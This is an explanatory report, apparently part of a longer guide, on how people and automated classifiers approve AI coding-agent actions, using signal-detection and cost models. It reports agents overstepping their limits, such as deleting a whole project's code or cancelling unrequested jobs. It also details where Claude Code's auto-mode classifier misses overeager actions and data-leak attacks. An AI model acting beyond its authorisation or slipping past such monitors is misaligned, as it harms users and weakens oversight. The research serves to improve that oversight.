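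An organisation can try to raise d′ by changing what it asks people to approve, what it shows them, or what they must do before they say yes.

### Commands and plans

A plan describes the agent's whole job, so the user can compare it with what they wanted, whereas a command shows one step, often without the purpose that determines whether it is acceptable. That may be why Claude Code users refuse 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this difference as a sign that users examine plans more closely.

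But a higher refusal rate doesn't prove better judgement, because a user could produce both figures without judging plans any better than commands. If they approve 98% of acceptable proposals and 30% of unacceptable ones, they will refuse 3% of commands when 1.5% of commands are unacceptable, and 39% of plans when 54% of plans are. The share of unacceptable plans could be that high, because a plan can be unacceptable as written if it leaves out one thing the user wanted. Refusing a plan also has little downside, since no work has started and the agent can revise it. To find out whether people judge plans better, an organisation would have to plant bad steps in some plans and check a sample of the plans users refused.

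Approving a plan also doesn't control how the agent carries it out. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing files, some of which show that this trust can be misplaced. One agent deleted files that the user had asked it to archive. Another had permission to delete only the files it had created, but deleted all of the project's code. Either agent could have presented a sensible plan first, so plan approval works best alongside a check for actions that depart from the plan.

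Reviewing the finished code can't replace reviewing the agent's actions, because a command can leak a password or delete a database without changing the code. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 64 (61%) also said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. Among the other developers, 67% said they often did so, a difference that chance could easily explain.

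The survey relies on developers' own accounts of their habits, and a quick approval of a routine action is not necessarily a mistake, so it doesn't measure b. But it suggests that training people in code review may not make them more careful with permission prompts. Warning them about risks may not help much either. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Heavy users may hear about more incidents and also approve more actions, but the gap remained after Wu, Wermke and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

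Developers who inspected diffs, which list exactly what changed in each file, were less likely to let through four types of action, including running destructive commands and reading secrets. The researchers suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check.

### Standing rules

With a standing rule, the user decides on a whole class of actions in advance, when they have time to think and no task is waiting. In principle, this should produce better decisions than a stream of prompts. Yan tested this in the simulated day described earlier, in which 7 of the assistant's 18 actions overreached. The 113 participants supervised the assistant under three designs.

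The first group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a language model let 8 required actions run and referred the other 10 actions, including all 7 overreach actions, to the participant. People in the third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

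| Design | People | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Total time per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 18.0 | 60% | 142 seconds |
| Model refers some actions | 44 | 10.0 | 54% | 120 seconds |
| Own standing rules | 35 | 10.9 | 40% | 129 seconds |

People with standing rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than those asked to approve each action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). They blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the model, but that difference was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Required actions nearly always went ahead in all three groups. The rules reduced the number of prompts, but once the time spent setting them was included, the time saved was too small to distinguish from chance.

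The main reason is that participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so 199 of the group's 245 overreach actions came back to them as prompts. They approved 133 of those (67%), while people who reviewed every action approved only 40% of overreach actions. Only 15 overreach actions ran automatically under "allow" rules, and "never" rules blocked the other 31.

Some increase in the approval rate was expected, because people who strongly objected to a kind of action could choose "never" and wouldn't see a prompt. This can't explain the whole gap, since the 133 approvals alone are 54% of all 245 overreach actions, still well above 40%. Setting rules may have made people feel that the agent was already under control, but we can't tell from the experiment why they approved more. They could have become more lenient or less sensitive, and we can't use the completion rate for required actions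 to tell which, because some of those actions ran without anyone judging them.

The size of the effect is also somewhat uncertain. Yan added participants to the standing-rules group after random assignment had ended. Among the randomly assigned participants, the gap between standing rules and approval of every action was 25.0 points, but only 16 of them had set rules.

Broad categories made firm rules hard to set. An "allow" rule for spending covers both the ride to the airport, which the task required, and a lounge pass nobody requested. But this doesn't explain the choices about private information. Both actions in that category were overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without stopping anything useful, yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". They couldn't know in advance what would happen that day, so keeping the decision open may have seemed prudent.

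Yan suggests showing people examples of the actions that an "ask" rule would send them for approval, and using their repeated decisions to propose narrower rules. For example, after someone approves several messages to one colleague, the system could offer to allow messages to that colleague and keep asking about new recipients. An organisation that relies on standing rules should count how many are "allow" or "never", because protection under an "ask" rule still depends on how the person responds to each approval prompt.

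### Showing effects instead of commands

Many approval prompts don't contain enough information to judge the proposed action. In 31 of the 290 reports that Zhong, Liao and colleagues studied, an uninformative approval prompt contributed to the problem. One prompt was for `python3 setup.py`, a routine-looking command that runs whatever code is in the file. Another showed a long line of shell code whose only effect was to replace one word in a file. In 80 of the 290 reports, including at least 6 of the 31 with an uninformative prompt, the user had set the agent to run without asking. People publish reports when something has gone wrong, so these counts don't show how often prompts are uninformative in ordinary use.

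A harmful script and a harmless one can produce the same approval prompt, as in the earlier example of hidden uploads. A stricter reviewer still can't tell them apart from the prompt, and can only refuse both more often.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents CAPER, a system that runs a command before deciding whether to keep its results.

1. Save a snapshot of the agent's workspace, which is isolated from the rest of the computer and has no network access.
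2. Run the command and record what it does, including changes to files, reads of protected files and attempts to connect to the internet.
3. Condense the record into a short report, typically about one kilobyte, with the exact changes to small text files.
4. Give the report to an approver, along with the command and the user's request.
5. If the approver says yes, keep the results. If not, restore the snapshot and tell the agent why.

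To test it, the researchers created 102 tasks in which an ordinary request led the agent to run a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each task also had a safe version, with the same request and command but a harmless tool. The approver was a language model. With the effects report, it blocked the command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and 1.0% of the safe versions. Without the report, it blocked the command in 61.8% of the safe versions.

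Those figures imply a d′ of at least 3.3. In the running example of 1,000 actions, a reviewer this accurate would refuse only about 10 good actions, and about two in three of their refusals would be correct, compared with one in eight for the original reviewer. Users would then have a reason to take refusals seriously. The calculation is optimistic, because real bad actions are more varied than files that disappear when they shouldn't.

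The researchers also compared the report with other kinds of information. Showing the approver the full conversation instead of the command alone lowered the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm from 44.1% to 17.6%, but raised the share of safe twins wrongly blocked from 52.0% to 61.8%, so much of the apparent improvement could have come from the approver being stricter. Asking the model to predict the command's effects cut harm to 3.9% but still left 61.8% of the safe twins blocked. Only the observed effects greatly reduced both errors, lowering harm to 7.8% and wrongly blocked twins to 1.0%.

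Even a good report is useful only if the approver can interpret it. When Wu, Chen and colleagues used a weaker model as the approver, adding the report reduced wrongly blocked twins from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. The report seems to have led the weaker model to approve some commands it should have stopped. A busy or inexperienced person could make the same mistake.

Running a command in advance also has limits. Restoring a snapshot can't recall an email or undo a payment, so the system has to block outside effects and report any the command attempts. A malicious tool could detect the test environment and do nothing harmful until later. The trial runs added about half a second to each command the approver allowed.

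Zhong, Liao and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds back all of an agent's changes until the user reviews and accepts them. The user approves a list of effects at the end of a session instead of dozens of commands during it. Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS requires the user's approval before the agent opens sensitive files. In their tests, agents that could see the effects of their own commands noticed and reversed hidden damage in 8 of 11 tasks. In the other 3, the damage was still held back for the user to review. The researchers did not measure how well people judge the final lists, and a list with hundreds of changes could be as hard to check as the prompts it replaced.

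### Better screens tested on people

Hossain and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about people. They studied actions that look harmless on their own but complete something the user has forbidden. For example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file, then asks for approval to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so nothing in the request itself looks wrong.

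Besides the conventional prompt described earlier, the study tested three fuller screens, each on 20 people. The first added the exact details of the request. The second also showed the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The third contained the same facts as the second, but linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect, for example, that an attachment came from raw invoice rows. It didn't indicate whether this broke the user's instructions.

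| Screen | Good actions approved (a) | Bad actions approved (b) | d′ | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 91.7% | 55.0% | 1.26 | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 90.0% | 43.3% | 1.45 | 23.4 seconds |
| Instructions and log | 87.5% | 32.5% | 1.60 | 38.6 seconds |
| Combined effect | 85.8% | 24.2% | 1.77 | 33.2 seconds |

The d′ values are calculated from the published counts. They rise with each screen, but the share of good actions approved falls, so people also became stricter. The gain in sensitivity was still worthwhile. If people with the conventional prompt had reduced b to 24.2% through strictness alone, they would have approved only about 71% of good actions instead of 86%.

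Most of the improvement came from adding facts rather than arranging them better. Compared with the log, the screen with the combined effect reduced the share of bad actions approved by an estimated 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 bad requests with either screen. The researchers did not register their analysis in advance and describe it as exploratory.

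People also rated the two fuller screens as much more demanding than the conventional prompt and took at least twice as long on them. For the 1,000 actions in the running example, moving from the conventional prompt to the combined-effect screen would reduce the loss by about 251 units at K = 50 and add about 4.7 hours of review time, treating the median times as averages. The change is worthwhile if a false rejection does at least as much harm as losing just over a minute of the reviewer's time.

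A real system would also have to work out the combined effect correctly. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues' monitoring software detected 89.2% of 120 violations. If reviewers did no better on the violations it missed than they do with a conventional prompt, b would be about 27.5% instead of 24.2%. It could be even higher if reviewers took the lack of a warning as a sign of safety.

Clearer information can also give people false confidence. Hossain and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a new display helped people find errors in an agent's work faster but left them more confident when they were wrong. This doesn't always happen. In their own study, people's confidence best matched their accuracy when they used the combined-effect screen. An organisation should still measure accuracy directly, because people may prefer a screen that doesn't help them.

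### Asking for reasons before a yes

A good approval screen helps only if the reviewer reads it. In *I'm Not Reading All of That*, a 2026 study of software engineers using coding agents, participants mostly described what happens when everything goes as intended, and few analysed or evaluated the agent's work in depth. One response is a *cognitive forcing function*, which requires the reviewer to do some thinking before the approval button works.

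Mitchell and colleagues propose several ways to make approvals more informative, but did not test them. Reviewers could record their own decision before seeing what the agent recommends, which would also leave a record for auditors. At risky moments, the screen could display the question "What assumption does this approval rest on?" or require the reviewer to verify something specific.

In the closest experiment, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI system's plan for a writing task and the draft that came with it. One group first answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, another answered what-if questions about how changing a key step would change the result, a third did both, and a control group did neither. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most,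 without making the task more mentally demanding. Doing both was no better and may have been worse. People thought the what-if questions were more helpful, so an organisation that asks reviewers which method they like could choose the weaker one.

Evidence from other fields is mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises research in which forcing functions reduced automatic acceptance of AI advice more reliably than explanations did. But it also describes an experiment with 373 people assessing psychiatric patients' risk of violence, where three such methods failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. They did worst among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. In another set of five studies, with 731 participants in total, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out from scratch. This suggests making an action easy to check before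 demanding that people think about it.

Most of these experiments focus on whether people stop accepting bad output, which isn't enough to show that sensitivity increased. Suppose a question lowers b in the running example from 30% to 20%. If a falls from 90% to 83%, d′ hasn't changed, and a stricter threshold might have had the same effect without the question. The question has made the reviewer better at telling good actions from bad ones only if a stays above 83%.

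Forced deliberation should help most with lapses. The reviewer described earlier clicks yes without reading on one prompt in ten. If having to answer a question made them read every prompt, the approval rate for bad actions (b) would fall from 30% to 22%. The rate for good actions (a) would fall from 90% to 89%, because the reviewer would now refuse some good actions they had approved unread. False acceptances would drop from 6.0 to 4.4, while refusals of good actions would rise from 98 to 109. At K = 50, total loss would fall by 67 units.

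If each answer took 20 seconds, 1,000 prompts would add 5.6 hours. The saving would justify that time only if a false rejection did at least as much harm as losing about five minutes of the reviewer's time. The 20 seconds is an assumption, and the actual time could be longer if people wrote careful answers or shorter if they learned to type "looks fine". Ghosh and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which people found the most effective methods frustrating, so some users might turn the questions off.

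Asking the approver for a reason can't reveal a fact that the screen leaves out, such as an upload's destination. It makes sense to add the destination to the screen first, then test whether a question about it catches any more bad uploads.

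## Deciding which actions go to a person

Fuller screens and questions add time to every review, so an organisation has to decide which actions are worth reviewing at all. Compared with simply running an action, a review prevents the harm from unacceptable actions that the reviewer refuses. Against that, it loses the acceptable actions the reviewer also refuses, and it takes time. With losses measured in false rejections, as before, and c for the cost of one review, review pays when

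base rate × K × (1 − b) − (1 − base rate) × (1 − a) > c

In the running example at K = 50, review prevents harm equivalent to 0.02 × 50 × 0.7 = 0.70 false rejections per action and loses 0.98 × 0.1 = 0.10 by refusing acceptable actions, for a net benefit of 0.60. The net benefit falls to 0.11 for a reviewer who catches 13.6% of unacceptable actions, like the testers in Anthropic's study, and refuses 3% of acceptable ones. If a false rejection wastes five minutes, the first reviewer can spend three minutes on each action before the time outweighs the benefit, and the second about half a minute.

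These figures compare each review with running everything. At K = 50, refusing everything would lead to a slightly smaller loss than running everything, and relative to refusing everything, the two reviews are worth 0.58 and 0.09. Running everything is usually the relevant baseline, because few teams would install an agent and then refuse all its actions.

Review can do harm even when it takes no time. If fewer than about 1 in 350 actions of some kind are unacceptable, the mistaken refusals by the reviewer in the running example add more loss than the correct ones prevent. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 actions are routine and include 1 unacceptable action, while the other 400 include 19. Compared with reviewing all 1,000, reviewing only the 400 lets 6.7 unacceptable actions run instead of 6.0, but refuses 38 acceptable ones instead of 98. The loss falls from 398 to 373 units, and the reviewer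 has 600 fewer prompts to read.

Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives a similar rule for software that reads invoices and bank statements. A person should check a field when

probability that the software read it correctly < 1 − r − c / L

where r is the chance that the field is still wrong after review and L is the loss from an error. With r at zero, this is Brom's formula for escalation. If a check costs 1 and leaves 1% of fields wrong, a field whose error costs 100 needs checking whenever confidence is below 98%, and a field whose error costs 20 only below 94%. A single confidence threshold for every field would therefore waste reviews on some and skip needed ones on others.

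Lonkar's rule leaves out the acceptable actions that the reviewer refuses. In the running example, it values a review at 0.70, and counting those refusals lowers the value to 0.60. Lonkar acknowledges that a fuller model may need to include errors introduced during review. The omission matters most when unacceptable actions are rare. If 1 action in 1,000 is unacceptable, the rule values a review at 0.035, but counting the mistaken refusals lowers the value to −0.065.

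### Run, ask or refuse

An automatic checker that estimates the risk of each action allows a rule with two thresholds. The rule runs actions below the lower one, refuses actions above the upper one and asks a person about the rest. For an action with probability p of being unacceptable, the expected losses are

- run: p × K
- refuse: 1 − p
- ask: c + p × K × b + (1 − p) × (1 − a)

The rule should take whichever is smallest. The next table gives the result for three reviewers at K = 50, where a review counts as 0.05 of a false rejection (15 seconds if a false rejection wastes five minutes).

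| Reviewer | Run without asking | Ask | Refuse without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never errs | below 0.1% | 0.1% to 95% | above 95% |
| a = 0.9, b = 0.3 | below 0.43% | 0.43% to 5.3% | above 5.3% |
| a = 0.97, b = 0.864 | below 1.2% | 1.2% to 2.1% | above 2.1% |

A perfect reviewer should see almost every action that carries any risk. The reviewer in the running example should not see an action with a 10% chance of being unacceptable, because their approval would not be strong enough evidence to justify running it. For the weakest reviewer, the range of risks worth sending for review is so narrow that a checker would have to estimate risk to within about a percentage point to use it. If a review cost more than about 0.10, that range would disappear.

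*A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) analyzes the case where the reviewer is perfect, the checker's probabilities are accurate and all errors are equally bad. If the checker gives a case probability p, the value of reviewing it is then the smaller of p and 1 − p, which is highest at 50%. If the number of reviews is fixed, the person should see the cases closest to 50%.

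That advice does not apply to actions that can do serious harm. With unequal losses, the value of a perfect review is the smaller of p × K and 1 − p. When K is 50, this value peaks at 0.98, where p is about 2%, and falls to 0.5 where p is 50%. An action that is as likely as not to be unacceptable is easy to decide, because the rule should refuse it. A team with limited review time should rank actions by the value of reviewing them and work down the list until the time runs out.

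In simulations with 10,000 cases each, Muric and Minton found that lowering the lower threshold increased the number of true positives and that the upper threshold had little effect. Both results follow from their formula, which counts every true positive above the lower threshold, whether the software or the person accepted it. If "positive" means "acceptable", this measure of success ignores unacceptable actions that run automatically. They also mention a version that weights each kind of error by its severity, and approvals need that version.

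All three rows of the table assume that the reviewer is as accurate on the uncertain actions as on any others. That is doubtful, because whatever makes an action hard for the checker to judge, such as an ambiguous instruction, may make it hard for a person too. An organisation should measure b with planted test actions that fall between its two thresholds.

### Waiting for a reviewer

The cost of a review includes the time an agent waits for it, which depends on how many other requests the reviewer has. In the simplest queueing model, requests arrive at random, one reviewer answers them in order, and the time each answer takes also varies at random. The average time from request to answer is then

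1 / (requests the reviewer can handle per hour − requests that arrive per hour)

A reviewer who can handle 60 requests an hour needs one minute for each. If 50 arrive per hour, the average wait, including the review, is 6 minutes. If 57 arrive, the average is 20 minutes, and about one request in twenty takes more than an hour. If 60 or more arrive, the queue keeps growing.

So a 14% increase in requests more than triples the wait, even though the reviewer works just as fast. This happens because a reviewer who is almost always busy has little time to clear the backlog when several requests arrive together.

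Each extra request also delays the ones behind it. Going from 50 requests an hour to 51 adds 40 minutes of waiting per hour across all the agents, and going from 57 to 58 adds 10 hours. Sending one more kind of action to a busy desk for review therefore delays everyone else's work, and a calculation that counts only the reviewer's minute leaves out that delay.

Suppose we count the harm of a false rejection as 1 and the harm of each minute of delay as 0.02. A 6-minute wait then does 0.12 of harm, which is more than the 0.11 that the weaker reviewer's judgement is worth. A 20-minute wait does 0.40 of harm. The running reviewer is still worth consulting at that delay, but only barely if the reviewer's time is expensive.

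At 57 requests an hour, adding a second reviewer who shares the queue cuts the average wait from 20 minutes to about 1.3, a larger drop than doubling the capacity might suggest. Two reviewers with separate queues of 57 requests an hour each would keep agents waiting an average of 20 minutes. Combining those queues into one of 114 an hour would cut the wait to about 10 minutes.

Real queues can be longer or shorter than the model predicts. Several agents may ask at once, for example at the start of the working day, which makes waits longer. But an agent that is waiting usually stops proposing new actions, so a team of ten agents can have at most about ten requests outstanding. If there are too few reviewers, agents then sit idle instead of adding to the queue.

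### Reviewers who tire as requests mount up

The queueing model treats the reviewer as equally accurate however many requests arrive. Turan drops that assumption and models a reviewer whose reliability depends on ℓ, the number of actions they have already reviewed:

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Reliability here is the probability that the reviewer stops a dangerous action. C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of reviews before fatigue begins. With C = 25, the reviewer stops every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews, then reliability falls by 2 percentage points with each further review. It is 60% after 45 reviews and reaches its floor of 20% after 65.

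Turan applied this to the 125 proposed actions mentioned earlier, 83 of which counted as dangerous. A language model gave each action a risk score, and every action above a chosen threshold went to the simulated reviewer. Lowering the threshold means fewer dangerous actions skip review, but the reviewer has more actions to check, tires, and misses more of the dangerous ones.

| Capacity (C) | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions that run at that share | Dangerous actions that run if everything is escalated |
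|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At all three capacities, escalating everything lets through more danger than escalating about two thirds. Accounting for fatigue changed the recommendation. When Turan ignored fatigue and compared policies on cost alone, escalating nearly everything had the lowest cost, because the risk scores were poor on these deliberately hard cases.

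Turan states plainly that the fatigue curve is an assumption. Nobody fitted its slope, floor or capacity to data from people. The model also assumes that reviewers start out perfect, which is unrealistic given that Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in their sessions. The model provides an argument that more review can reduce safety, but its percentages are not forecasts for any real team.

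The result also depends on the order in which actions arrive. In this model, each review affects only later ones. If the reviewer saw the riskiest actions first, adding less risky ones at the end could only increase the number of dangerous actions caught, since reliability never falls below 20%. Escalating too much is harmful because routine requests use up the reviewer's attention before the dangerous ones arrive. Agents usually need an answer before they can continue, so a team can rarely sort a day's requests by risk, but it can postpone requests that can wait.

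Applying the formula to the running example shows why selection matters more when unacceptable actions are rare. If one reviewer with C = 25 sees all 1,000 actions, and the 20 unacceptable ones are evenly spread, the reviewer catches about 5. If a checker instead picks out 60 actions, including 15 of the unacceptable ones, the same reviewer catches about 12, even without seeing the other 5.

### Rules that adapt to the reviewer

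A rule can also change during the day as the reviewer's accuracy changes. Researchers who study "learning to defer" train software to decide which cases to handle itself and which to pass to an expert. Their work includes the two systems mentioned earlier that allow for an expert whose accuracy varies.

FALCON, a system by Zhang and colleagues, decides which cases to send to an expert whose accuracy changes over a session. In one of the fatigue curves they use, for a session of 200 cases, the expert's accuracy starts at 90%, rises to 100% after 10 cases, completes half of its eventual drop by about case 75 and ends near 70%. The software bases each decision on the case itself and the number of cases the expert has already handled. It learns by trial and error to maximise the number of correct decisions while keeping the expert's share of cases between two limits. For example, to have the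 software handle about 40% of cases, they limit the expert's share to between 55% and 65%.

FALCON learns to save the expert for cases where they help most, because each case they review makes them less accurate on later ones. In tests on four sets of images, it outperformed earlier methods even when the simulated experts tired in ways not seen in training. The simulated experts don't recover during a session, so the results can't show when to schedule a break.

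Mou and colleagues assume no particular curve. Their system tracks the expert's latest verified answer and defers when it estimates that the expert is at least as likely to be right as it is. They tested it on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech. For the photographs, the simulated expert's accuracy varied in the same way as that of real people who had labelled the same kind of image.

FALCON can run without feedback on whether the expert's recent answers were right, but its training depends on plausible fatigue curves. The system by Mou and colleagues can adapt to unpredicted changes in the expert's performance, but it gets information about the expert only from the cases it defers. If it stops deferring to someone after a run of mistakes, its record of that person stays at the last result, with no evidence of any recovery. For approvals, occasional planted test actions would supply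 that evidence.

Both systems count all mistakes equally, so neither is ready for actions where one false acceptance is as bad as 50 false rejections. A simpler rule can account for the unequal losses using the three-way table above. Early in a session, the team asks about actions in the range for a fresh reviewer. As reviews accumulate and planted actions show that b is rising, the team narrows the range from both ends. It lets slightly riskier actions run without asking, and refuses or postpones others that a fresh reviewer could have judged.

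### An automated first check

Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026, is the best-documented system that sorts actions before a person sees them. Each action passes through up to three tiers.

1. Tools that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, run at once, as do actions that the user's own narrow rules allow.
2. Edits to files inside the project also run at once, because developers can inspect and undo them through version control.
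3. Everything else goes to a classifier, a language model that decides whether to block the action. This includes shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

The classifier works in two stages. In the first, a model gives an immediate yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. Flagged actions go to the second stage, where the same model receives the same information but reasons before answering.

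The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent couldn't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and the tool output because it may contain hostile instructions. Including both made the classifier worse at spotting overeager actions, where the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. When it saw only the commands, the classifier had the fewest misses, but it blocked things the user had plainly requested. Even with the chosen inputs, if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's identifier or invented it.

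Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own staff, 52 real overeager actions and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubles the misses. If the first two columns describe comparable actions, it also improves discrimination, raising d′ from about 2.9 to 3.6. The miss rate of 17% is imprecise because it represents only about 9 of 52 actions. Its 95% interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%.

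At K = 50, the second stage reduces the loss only if fewer than about 1.5% of the actions reaching the classifier are unacceptable. The share is probably that low in ordinary coding, but in the running example it is 2%, and the first stage alone would give a smaller loss. A person could also judge the actions that the first stage flags and the second clears. Auto mode doesn't do this, but the published rates allow an estimate for 1,000 actions.

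| Rule | Unacceptable actions that run | Acceptable actions refused | Human reviews | Loss at K = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 1.3 | 83 | 0 | 149 |
| Both stages | 3.4 | 4 | 0 | 174 |
| Both stages, with the running reviewer deciding disagreements | 1.9 | 12 | 81 | 109 |

The losses exclude the reviewer's time, which would add about 4 units at 0.05 per review. The last row is optimistic, because unacceptable actions that the second stage cleared after reasoning are probably harder than average for people to recognize too. With the weaker reviewer, the loss would be about 162, so most of the gain depends on having a reviewer who reads the prompts.

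In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had authorised. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, a set of proposed code changes), and the classifier treated this as permission for a command that overwrites shared history. Rewriting the classifier's instructions to fix this did more harm than good.

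Anthropic has since given the classifier more context, such as whether a repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, supplied artificial attacks before and after the change, and the miss rate on them fell from 12% to 7%. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

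Anthropic also compared real manually approved and auto mode sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model classified 6.3% of the manually approved sessions as containing serious harm the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and flagged sessions are not typical. The gap is consistent with the tester study but is weaker evidence than an experiment.

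According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), new sessions on every plan now start in auto mode by default. A project's own files can't switch off the checks. If they specify the mode that skips permissions, the session starts with manual approval instead.

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even though the classifier caught far more than people did in the study. Human review can add protection when an action needs approval from both. In the running example at K = 500, relying on the classifier alone would give a loss of about 1,704 units, more than the 980 from refusing everything. Requiring approval from both the classifier and the example's reviewer would give a loss of about 611, if they err independently.

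### A harder test of the same classifier

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on tasks where the user's aim is clear but the limits are not. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 prompts covering four kinds of maintenance work. The prompts vary in how precisely they name the target, how much a mistake could affect and how risky the action is.

BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports results for the four tasks, which were deleting old branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and clearing out stored files. The agent took 253 actions that changed something. A stronger language model, with human checks, judged whether each action was within what the user had authorised. Of the 142 unauthorised actions, 115 ran, a miss rate of 81%, while auto mode blocked 22 of the 111 authorised ones (20%).

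On these tasks, auto mode allowed 80% of the acceptable actions and 81% of the unacceptable ones. The likelihood ratio of an approval was therefore about 0.99, so an approval gave almost no information about whether an action was acceptable.

Part of the difference from Anthropic's 17% arises because AmPermBench counted edits to project files, which never reach the classifier. These edits made up 93 of the 253 actions, and agents often made them when the command they expected to use was missing. But the edits can't explain all of the misses. Even if all 93 were unacceptable, the classifier must have let through at least 22 of the 49 remaining unacceptable actions, or 45%.

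The choice of actions probably explains much of the remaining difference. Anthropic's 52 cases came from real sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so a person had noticed that something was wrong. Ji and colleagues deliberately wrote tasks whose permitted scope was unclear. Anthropic found that unclear consent was the weakness in its own misses, and almost all of AmPermBench consists of such cases. The same ambiguity would also raise false alarms, from 0.4% on routine work to 20%.

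The tests also used different standards for an unacceptable action, one based on Anthropic employees' reactions and the other on a model applying the benchmark's own limits. Some users might have been content with actions that the benchmark counts as overreach, as with the airport call in Yan's experiment. The 253 actions also came from at most 128 sessions, and one misunderstanding can produce several bad actions in a row, so the 81% figure is less certain than it would be with 253 independent actions.

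Another organisation's miss rate would depend on its own mix of unacceptable actions, so it should not expect either number. If a tenth of those actions resembled the ones in AmPermBench and the rest resembled Anthropic's 52, auto mode would miss about 23%. If half did, it would miss about 49%. A team can estimate its mix by looking at the instructions its users type.

Letting a model set permissions before work starts doesn't avoid the problem. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) describes a benchmark in which leading models set permissions this way, withholding some access the task needed and granting some it didn't. When the instruction doesn't state the limits, a checker can probably help most by having the agent ask the user what they meant.

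### Watching and interrupting

People can also supervise an agent without approving anything in advance, by watching its work and stopping it when something goes wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) shows that many experienced users of Claude Code were starting to work this way before auto mode existed. The share of sessions that ran with every action approved automatically rose from about 20% among people with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% by 750 sessions.

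More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this to mean that new users rarely need to interrupt because they check each step beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when needed.

That is plausible, but the interruption rate doesn't measure what share of harmful actions users caught, because nobody counted the ones they failed to interrupt. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The comparison is also between people at different stages, and those who reach 750 sessions may have been more confident from the start. A language model sorted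 the reasons, and the data cover only one company's products.

People are less involved when agents do harder tasks. On Anthropic's API, which other companies use to build agents, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Anthropic suggests this may be because approving every step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and because complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users.

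Fast, irreversible actions need approval beforehand, but for slow, reversible ones it is often enough that the user can interrupt the agent. Suppose a user glances at the screen every ten minutes. If the agent spends twenty minutes rewriting the wrong part of a program, the user gets two chances to notice, and version control can restore the old code. If it deletes a database in two seconds, the chance that a glance falls within those two seconds is about 1 in 300, and stopping the agent afterwards does not restore the data.

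Irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer, seem to be rare. Anthropic's model classified only 0.8% of actions on the programming interface as irreversible. If that estimate holds for a team, a reviewer who receives 50 requests an hour could cover all the irreversible actions of agents that together take about 6,250 actions an hour. However, the model had a limited view of each system, and a reversible action can still do serious harm if nobody notices it in time.

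The agent can also decide when to involve a person. On the most complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Of these stops, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches, 13% to clarify a vague request and 11% to get approval for an action. Such questions could help when instructions are unclear, which auto mode handles badly, although Anthropic cautions that Claude may not stop at the right moments.

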